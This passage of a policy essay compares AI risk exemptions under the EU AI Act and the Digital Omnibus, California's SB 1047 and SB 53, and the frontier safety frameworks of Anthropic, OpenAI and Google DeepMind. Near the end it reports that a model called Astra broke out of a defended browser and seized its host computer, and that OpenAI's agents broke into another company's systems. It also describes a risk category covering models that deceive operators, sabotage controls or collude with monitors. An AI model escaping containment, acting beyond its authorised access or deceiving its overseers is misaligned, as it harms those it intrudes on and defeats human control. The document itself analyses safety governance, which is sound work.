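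The Commission gives two similar examples from recruitment. Software that analyses anonymous records of past hiring decisions to find possible bias is exempt. Software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring patterns might otherwise meet the condition on past decisions, but in the Commission's example it can't be exempt because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

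Under this override, a provider must carry out all the high-risk duties even if it has excellent evidence that its profiling is accurate and fair. One reason to accept such a strict rule is that people rarely learn that software has given them a poor score, so a provider that wrongly judged its own system harmless might never receive a complaint.

The rule uses a function, profiling, as a stand-in for several hazards, such as discrimination and intrusion into private life. This makes it easy to apply but imprecise. It keeps harmless profiling tools in the high-risk tier and doesn't address systems that harm people without evaluating them. It also applies only to listed uses, so an online shop can profile its customers without its system being classed as high-risk.

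Article 6(3) lifts either all of the high-risk duties or none, so the override leaves a profiling system subject to every one of them. A rule that granted relief hazard by hazard could keep the duties that protect people from unfair profiling and lift the rest.

### Who decides, and who can object

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and no regulator has to approve the decision in advance. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must write an assessment that covers four points:

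- the system's intended purpose
- why the system would normally be high-risk
- which exempting condition it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people

The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check there whether a provider has relied on the exemption. But entries for police, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The provider keeps the written assessment and hands it over if an authority asks for it.

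If an authority doubts the provider's judgement, it can evaluate the system, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and demand corrective action. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements.

Article 6 sets no date for repeating the assessment. The exemption most clearly lapses when the system's purpose changes. If a customer turns an exempt tool for sorting applications into one that ranks applicants, the customer takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. No comparable rule requires the original provider to reassess its system after a certain number of errors or complaints.

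### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have ended registration for systems that providers had themselves judged exempt. Providers would still have written their assessments, but authorities would have had to find the systems some other way before asking to see the assessments.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both restored registration, and they simplified the information that providers must enter. Their resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Keeping the register was sensible because an authority can't check providers' judgements of their own systems without at least a list of those judgements.

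The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act largely exempts systems that reached the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

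The third change excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency, quality control or other purposes unrelated to safety. For example, a program that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally be excluded, but one that detects people in the doorway would not. The exclusion doesn't apply if a malfunction would endanger health or safety, so the waiting-time program would still count as a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift with its doors open.

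Products also fall outside this part of the high-risk tier if they need a third-party check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The provider of a lift program therefore has to consider what the program is for and what happens when it fails. Article 6(3) has no explicit rule about malfunctions, and all four of its conditions describe what the provider intends the system to do.

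### A hard case: a tool that tidies CVs

Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for nursing jobs. An AI tool reads each CV and enters the applicant's qualifications, licences and years of experience in a database. A recruiter then searches the database for registered nurses with at least five years' experience and reads only the CVs that match.

The European Commission's draft gives a very similar tool as an example and exempts it because it has a limited function and no "material impact" on selection. The draft calls the tool's work a narrow procedural task but cites the condition on preparatory tasks. This mismatch may not matter much, because a procedural task that comes before the assessment can meet both conditions.

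The exemption is narrow. The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CVs against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The hospital's tool could therefore fill in the database, but it would become high-risk if it also selected the candidates.

The provider has to consider whether the tool evaluates people. The tool can record that an applicant worked as a nurse from 2018 to 2024, but if it estimated her competence from her career history, it would probably be profiling her. The provider must also consider whether the tool is part of a larger system. If its database feeds an AI program that ranks the nurses, the combination would probably not qualify for the exemption.

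But the provider could easily overlook uneven errors. Suppose 300 applicants trained locally and 100 trained abroad, and the tool misreads the experience of 2% of the first group and 15% of the second because it misinterprets foreign job titles. The search then leaves out 21 qualified nurses, six who trained locally and 15 who trained abroad. The tool has not scored or profiled anyone, but its mistakes are more than seven times as likely to exclude a nurse who trained abroad as one who trained locally.

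The tool could also endanger patients. If it uses a language model to tidy the text, the model might add a licence that the applicant never claimed. The hospital should check licences before hiring anyone, but a busy recruiter might trust the database, especially if it has usually been right. The provider of a high-risk system would have to consider this kind of foreseeable misuse.

Authorities might catch these problems if they read Article 6(3) strictly. A tool that hides 15 qualified nurses materially influences who gets a job, and the Commission says that authorities should interpret the exemptions narrowly, so an authority could conclude that the tool was high-risk all along. But somebody would have to measure the errors first, and none of the four points in the provider's written assessment requires this. The exemption also lifts duties including the examination for bias and the analysis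 of misuse, which might have shown that the exemption was a mistake.

Imposing every high-risk duty on every filing tool would still be excessive, because human clerks also misfile CVs and discrimination law applies to the hospital whichever method it uses. But that law helps most when an applicant suspects unfair treatment, and a nurse who never hears back has no reason to suspect that the database misfiled her CV.

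A smaller duty would fit the problem better. Providers of tools that extract facts about people could be required to compare error rates across the main groups of applicants and add the results to the assessment they already have to write. The Omnibus has made such checks easier by adding Article 4a, which lets providers of systems outside the high-risk tier process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article expressly creates no obligation to look for such bias.

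## California's SB 1047: an exemption for models shown to lack hazardous capabilities

In 2024 the California legislature considered an exemption based on what a model can do, whereas the EU's Article 6(3) exempts systems that play only a minor role in a decision. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have let the developer of a very large model avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that the model couldn't enable a catastrophe. Legislators removed this exemption before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed.

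The bill applied to "covered models". In early drafts these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, or models expected to perform about as well. In June 2024 Wiener replaced the performance test with a requirement that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. The bill was meant for future models, since the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the required compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that month.

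### What a developer had to show

The exemption began as a "positive safety determination". Under the March draft, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), every developer of a covered model had to consider before training whether it could make this determination. Later drafts made this step optional and renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption". The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), was the last to contain it.

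A model qualified if it had no "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it, and injures someone or steals or harms property
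- other grave threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

An ability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model. Under the June text, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model that did *not* qualify for the exemption. So if exempt models could already find a certain kind of software flaw, finding the same flaws would not make a new model hazardous. The condition had an odd result for physical harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot might not count, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

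The list left out most of the harms that AI models already cause, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and psychological harm to users. It also left out manipulation, which the EU code names as a specified risk. A campaign to manipulate an election might have fallen under "other grave threats", but the bill didn't settle this. Other laws applied to all of these harms whether or not a model was exempt.

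The developer also had to consider what other people might do to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards or connecting it to other software. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new data. A developer that tested a finished model had to explain how its tests covered such changes, allowed for a safety margin, and addressed the possibility that the model could help create a more dangerous one. The explanation had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill gave no figure for the safety margin.

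If a customer fine-tuned an exempt model with up to a quarter of the original training compute, the result was still a "derivative model", on which the bill imposed few separate duties. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right. A customer could thus change a model substantially without ending its exemption, unless the developer should have foreseen the danger.

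### Two standards of proof

Until June, the bill required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The 5 June text instead required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close, and specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

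Suppose a developer tests its model on 200 difficult problems about chemical weapons, and the model solves none. Two of the five chemists who review the results still suspect that a skilled user could get dangerous help with better prompts. On a literal reading of the first standard, the developer has not excluded that possibility. Under the second, it could claim the exemption if it had good reason to think the two chemists were wrong.

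The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, saw the new wording as a clarification, because reasonable assurance is a familiar standard in other areas of law. Both standards would have left a court to decide what was reasonable, and neither gave a probability. But the change still mattered for an exemption based on tests, because tests set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. The new standard made the exemption usable by accepting some risk that the tests had missed something, whereas the old one, read strictly, would have made it almost impossible to use.

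The bill's standard changed again in August 2024, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The exemption was already gone by then, so this last change affected only the developer's general duties.

### Qualifying before training

A developer could also claim the exemption before training, when there was nothing to test, by comparing the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to have "an equal or lesser general capability" than either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that was already exempt. The developer then certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. The office did not have to approve the claim.

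Suppose a leading company had spent months testing a model and found that it qualified for the exemption. A smaller company planning a weaker model could have pointed to that result and started training immediately. Only companies building the most capable models would have had to make the case from scratch, which would have avoided a lot of duplicated work.

The weakness of SB 1047's comparison was that it used "general capability", which measures models overall. The EU code's security exemption also compares models overall, but the code's comparison with a reference model does not. If the smaller company trained Beta mainly on software attacks, Beta could be weaker than Alpha overall but better at disabling a power grid. A careful developer would not have claimed the exemption for Beta, because its definition still required reasonable assurance about every hazard on the list, but a less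 careful one could have relied on the comparison alone.

Comparisons could also spread a mistake. If Alpha's tests missed an ability, Beta's developer would inherit the error, and so would anyone who later compared a model with Beta.

A developer might also train a model that turned out more capable than it had predicted. If it had acted in good faith, it could avoid a violation by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the ordinary duties.

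### What the exemption lifted

A developer without an exemption had to protect the model's weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut the model down completely. It had to write and follow a safety protocol, add safeguards before release, and certify its compliance every year. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained.

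The exemption was whole-model relief, lifting either all of these duties or none. A developer with excellent evidence that its model lacked hazardous cyberattack capabilities, but doubts about its biological capabilities, kept every duty, including those that concerned only cyberattacks.

There is a reasonable case for this exemption. Most of the duties existed to prevent the harms on the hazard list, and a model had to be cleared of all of them to qualify, so the relief roughly matched the assessment. The exceptions were general safeguards such as securing the weights, which also protects against uses the list omitted. For example, a thief could use stolen weights to run thousands of small frauds.

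The Assembly committee described exempt models as free from all of the bill's later requirements, but the 5 June text kept some incident reporting. Developers had to report four kinds of incident within 72 hours, and two of them still applied to exempt models:

| Incident | Must the developer of an exempt model report it? |
|---|---|
| The model acts on its own in a way that makes the use of a hazardous capability more likely | Yes |
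| Someone uses a hazardous capability without authorisation | Yes |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights, or they escape | No |
| Important technical or administrative controls fail | No |

Both of the remaining reports were required only when a hazardous capability was involved. If an exempt model harmed people in a way not on the bill's list of hazards, its developer would not have had to tell the state. Incident reporting thus lost much of its value for exempt models.

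The bill dealt better with poor tests. An exemption was "unreasonable", and gave no protection, if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests and so reached the wrong conclusion. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if a standards body, or another developer with a comparable model, had identified it before the model's release. For example, if a competitor discovered in March that models of this kind could sabotage water-treatment plants, a developer that released its own model in May without checking for this ability couldn't rely on its exemption if the model turned out to have it. The rule seems to have applied even if the competitor had kept the discovery secret, which would have been harsh.

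If the competitor had made the discovery in July instead, the exemption would have remained reasonable. The bill had no clause expressly ending an exemption because of evidence that appeared after release. The Attorney General, who would have enforced the bill, could have argued that a developer loses the exemption once it can no longer give reasonable assurance, but an explicit rule for when the exemption ends would have been much clearer.

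### Why the Assembly removed it

The Assembly committee voted 8–0 on 18 June 2024 for an amended bill without the exemption, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The committee gave several reasons in its analysis.

It objected that developers would certify their own models, and do so before the models existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train the model before qualifying. This was a misreading, because a developer could train without an exemption if it first put the ordinary safeguards in place, and could claim the exemption later if the finished model passed its tests.

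The committee also argued that the bill assumed models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This is a better argument, but the committee conceded in the same analysis that models at 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. That would have helped developers if all models of a certain size proved harmless, but not a developer whose model was harmless when others of its size were not.

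The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol, assess the model's risks and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor before using or releasing it. The earlier list of harms had measured those from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only in dollars, and the committee added mass casualties.

Some supporters of the bill regretted the removal of the exemption. Mowshowitz had praised it shortly before as an excellent protection against regulating harmless models by mistake. Others complained afterwards that removing it made no one safer and made compliance more expensive, especially for companies well behind the leaders, which could no longer qualify for the exemption by pointing to a stronger model.

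They were right about the cost. A developer could argue that a weak model needed few safeguards before release, but it still had to pay for the protocol, the security and eventually the audit. The claim that safety gained nothing is less convincing. If a developer's tests had missed a dangerous ability, the amended bill would still have required the developer to protect the weights and report all four kinds of incident. Whether this was worth the money depends on how often tests miss something serious, and in June 2024 nobody had good evidence about that for models of this size.

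The exemption had been dropped from the bill three months before the veto, so the veto was not a judgment on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) quotes a passage of Newsom's veto message in which he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

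### Later state laws: compute and revenue

Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI, and in September 2025 the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue criterion. A "large frontier developer" is one whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

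| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers only |
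| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large developers only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers only |

A smaller developer thus gets relief without any evidence about its model. A company with revenues of $400 million could train an unusually dangerous model without having to publish a risk assessment. The legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

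SB 53 also has a shorter hazard list, with no general category for other grave threats. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

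New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, uses nearly the same triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same compute threshold and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The law exempts universities doing academic research and a research consortium called Empire AI, according to BillTrack50 (2026). This exemption also depends on who built the model rather than what it can do, since a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's.

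Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that all three laws exclude some risks, such as those from information already publicly available in similar form.

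SB 53 has no exemption for models that testing shows to be low-risk, and the law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois laws mention none. SB 53 also didn't adopt the working group's idea of a reporting exemption for developers that test enough. California and New York let developers follow an approved federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own rules. In California, the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules, so this avoids duplicate work without reducing the duty to report.

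### Whether a certificate can reduce duties

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system of officially recognised AI auditors. The state must develop the criteria for recognising them by 2028. No developer has to hire one, and the text of the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no provision that lifts a safety duty after a successful audit.

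If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An earlier draft would have given developers much more. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given them a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. Under a version summarised by the legislative tracker Plural, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

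Suppose auditors certify a model after testing its ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the model then persuades a patient to stop taking essential medicine. Under the draft, the developer could have tried to use the certificate against the patient's family in court, even though the auditors never tested the model's medical advice. Under the enacted law, the court can consider what the auditors tested and give the certificate little weight.

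### How test results still matter under SB 53

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 came closer to restoring the exemption. It would have required developers to explain how, if at all, they excluded models from their safety protocols for posing no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law dropped this requirement. It requires a large developer's framework to apply to its frontier models and does not mention such exclusions.

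A low test result can still reduce a model's safeguards under SB 53, because the law lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds without state approval and describe how it will respond to its assessment results. If a model scores below the threshold for help with biological weapons, the company's framework may require no special filter, and SB 53 doesn't require one either. The company must follow its published framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

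## AI developers' own frameworks: which hazards decide a model's safeguards

The frameworks that SB 53 makes compulsory for large developers began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published such documents after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and notes that laws increasingly use them to hold developers accountable.

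All three companies use the same basic method. They choose a hazard, define how capable a model must be before that hazard becomes serious, and test new models against this threshold. They add safeguards against the hazard only when a model reaches the threshold, or when they can't rule out that it has. Lighter safeguards are therefore the default, so a developer doesn't have to qualify for relief.

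### How OpenAI's thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three "tracked" categories. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and *Critical* if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

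| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards due at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat without human help | Security; protection against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Security; protection against misuse; protection against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
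| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security |

In every category, the rule at Critical is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Relief applies hazard by hazard, so a model rated High only in biology needs secure weights and protection against being misused to make weapons, but no extra protection against hacking requests.

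The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model causes harm without any malicious user. However, OpenAI may require a separate report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category and can also work towards a harmful goal for long periods without direction.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. If the scores are too low, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts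 to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

OpenAI also has a simpler rule for models it derives from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning it or training a smaller model to imitate it. If the earlier model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule is looser than the EU code's comparison with a reference model, which requires benchmark results for each hazard.

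### The hazard lists in late 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the EU code and California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic has also revised its policy repeatedly, and version 3.3 took effect the same month, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

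| Framework | Hazards with thresholds or tiers | Other hazards it names | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 | Chemical and biological weapons, with a separate threshold for novel ones; AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Sabotage by the model, which Anthropic covers in risk reports | Anthropic publishes a new version and logs the change |
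| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five "research" categories, including nuclear and radiological threats and undermining safeguards | OpenAI applies five criteria and reviews the list periodically |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; CBRN threats; loss of control | Harmful manipulation, without tiers | OpenAI follows its own risk assessment and legal requirements |
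| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Reasoning that could help a model undermine human control, with exploratory levels | Google DeepMind publishes a new version |

A list can also become more detailed, as Anthropic's log shows. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its AI research threshold in two, with one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

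OpenAI has the clearest rules for adding a hazard. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can construct them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition.
- *Net new*: people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
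- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can be done to prevent it after the triggering event.

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is the most troubling, because it can keep a hazard off the list for being hard to test, however dangerous it is. The requirement makes sense for a threshold, since OpenAI can't enforce one it can't test.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked categories to its research categories. It argued that building a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The scarcity of fissile material is a reason to think the risk is low, but the classification of the relevant knowledge is only a reason to think that OpenAI can't measure the risk well.

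### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The same update removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Before the update, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. A persuasion rating one level higher could therefore have blocked a release.

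This timing looks bad but doesn't show that OpenAI's reasons were wrong. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria, which concern severe harms, and that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. It said it would handle the rest through other policies.

OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It plausibly failed on severity, because most influence campaigns don't kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It also plausibly failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since opinions usually change slowly and other people can respond. It can hardly have failed on measurability in general, since the company had been testing and rating persuasion.

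That last criterion excludes some very serious harms, though. Suppose a group uses an AI model for two years to persuade millions of people to refuse a vaccine, and thousands of them die. The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition. But health officials could have answered the campaign while it was under way, so OpenAI might not count the harm as irremediable, even if the officials failed.

The argument about society-wide solutions is stronger, but it doesn't justify dropping the tests. An influence campaign might consist of thousands of ordinary-looking messages from different accounts, and a company is more likely to notice this by monitoring use than by testing the model before release. But the company would still want to know how persuasive the model is when deciding how closely to monitor it.

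Experts disagreed about the update. Fortune reported that some praised its clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, but noted that other companies shared several of the faults he criticised. Five months after OpenAI's update, which dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

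OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists, because the EU code requires companies to assess it. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it, so no test result can move a model into a stricter class. The company says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three EU risks, but prefers to monitor manipulation after release. This is hard to reconcile with the code, which requires evaluations and estimates for all four, unless OpenAI does more than its framework describes.

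### What still applies to a hazard off the list

Leaving a hazard off the tracked list doesn't remove every safeguard against it. For persuasion, OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. For nuclear weapons, it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests and tests whether they do.

OpenAI no longer has to measure persuasion before each major release or hold the model back until safeguards are adequate. Nor does it have to publish persuasion results, because its promise to publish capability evaluations covers only the tracked categories. A refusal policy also works differently from a threshold, because the policy can stay the same while the model becomes much more capable.

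OpenAI gives the research categories an intermediate status, promising to study how each could cause harm, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The category called *undermining safeguards* covers models that deceive their operators, sabotage controls or collude with the AI systems that monitor them. OpenAI may respond to such a tendency by requiring safeguards that work despite it, but only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category.

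That gap matters because models below High may still be harmful, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. Its Frontier Governance Framework puts models in the lowest cyber tier even if they give "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods of attack. The tier is low compared with what stronger models could do, but such assistance could still help attackers harm a target like a small hospital.

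Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026, is "not designed to be comprehensive", and it promises to deal with further legal requirements separately. This limited scope is reasonable for an internal policy that focuses on catastrophes. But a law that relies on such a policy can't assume that a company has examined a particular hazard just because it has a framework.

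### Decisions when a company cannot rule out danger

Suppose a company decides that a score of 70 on a test of laboratory planning would suggest a dangerous level of skill. Its new model scores 66, but a consultant raises that to 69 with better prompts. The company hasn't shown that the model is dangerous and can't confidently show that it is safe, so the model's safeguards depend on which of these the company has to prove.

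An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 2 or ASL-2, only if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with CBRN weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under the plan Anthropic published in October 2024, ASL-3 would include real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for misuse, rapid responses to newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), and stricter security for the weights. The filters are aimed mainly at weapons, but better security also protects against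 other misuse of a stolen model.

In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but such omissions could easily matter for a model close to a threshold, so Anthropic had good reason to distrust a narrow pass.

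Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was less clear-cut. The company determined that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had already promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them, and the report covered some of this. Publishing it seems a sensible response when the test can no longer clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

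A model can also fall on different sides of two thresholds for related hazards. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was split this way across its chemical and biological thresholds. A split can happen because a model might be able to help a chemistry graduate make a known nerve agent but not help a team of experts design a new pathogen. Its developer would then have good grounds for strong filters, but not for any extra measures that a threshold for novel weapons would bring. Anthropic had revised its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May to match more closely the danger it had in mind. A model's status can therefore change because the company has redefined a threshold, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

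OpenAI has made similar decisions about cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first model it had treated this way. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. But its Preparedness Framework doesn't clearly require this. If a model's scores are below the chosen level, the Safety Advisory Group is free to stop there.

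OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows the value of acting early. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

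By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and the model discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer it was running on. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. If the company had waited for this conclusion before acting, Astra would have run under weaker monitoring for another 25 days.

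In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. But in late October 2026, after OpenAI had rated two models Critical, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards were adequate for a Critical model when it already had one and wanted to release it. In July, before the rating, experts had told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might already have crossed a level at which its policy required a pause.

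OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. But OpenAI also set the conditions for starting again and decided when it had met them, which makes the halt a much weaker constraint than one that an outsider has to lift.

The second model that OpenAI rated Critical is GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security reports that it costs half as much as its predecessor, and that OpenAI suggests using it to enter invoices into accounting software. A rule based on intended use might have treated it as harmless office software. Under a capability threshold, it keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra, because an attacker could buy the same model for a different purpose.

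### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

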